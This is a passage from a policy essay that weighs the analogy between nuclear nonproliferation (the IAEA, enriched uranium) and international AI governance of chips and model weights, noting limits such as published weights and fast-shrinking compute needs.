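Backovsky and Bryson accept most of these differences but think they matter less than the critics suppose. They argue that nuclear technology also has many uses, including in medicine and farming, and that the IAEA deals with all of them. They add that AI runs on physical machines that take up space and use electricity, and that it is normal for any institution to learn from mistakes.

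The point about physical machines is convincing for chips. The point about many uses is weaker, because inspectors can measure how far a country has enriched its uranium and infer what it might be for, whereas a chip that trains a weapons model looks the same as one that recommends films. Learning from mistakes is also a poor plan for model weights, because the first mistake may be permanent.

Sastry and colleagues favour the comparison between chips and uranium, but they acknowledge its most serious flaw, which is that someone with a model's published weights can skip the expensive training stage, whereas someone with a bomb design still needs enriched uranium. Barnett estimates that a model that takes 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train can run on a few.

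A second real difference, which Kamel also raises, is the pace of change. If the inspectors' benchmark of 25 kg of uranium-235 had shrunk threefold each year, it would have fallen to about 100 g after five years. No inspection system could have coped with that for long. The IAEA also had thirteen years to build its skills before the NPT took effect in 1970. Backovsky and Bryson see this as a reason to create an AI agency early, but it is an equally good reason to expect less from such an agency.

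These objections show that governments could not guard weights as they guard uranium, but the lessons about how sellers and governments behave still apply. Three countries that can all supply the same machine face the same temptation whether it enriches uranium or etches silicon. Members of any group that decides by consensus can block changes, and powerful members will look for exceptions when they have something to sell. CoCom had these problems with computers, and the EU had some of them with bank messages, so they are not unique to nuclear technology.
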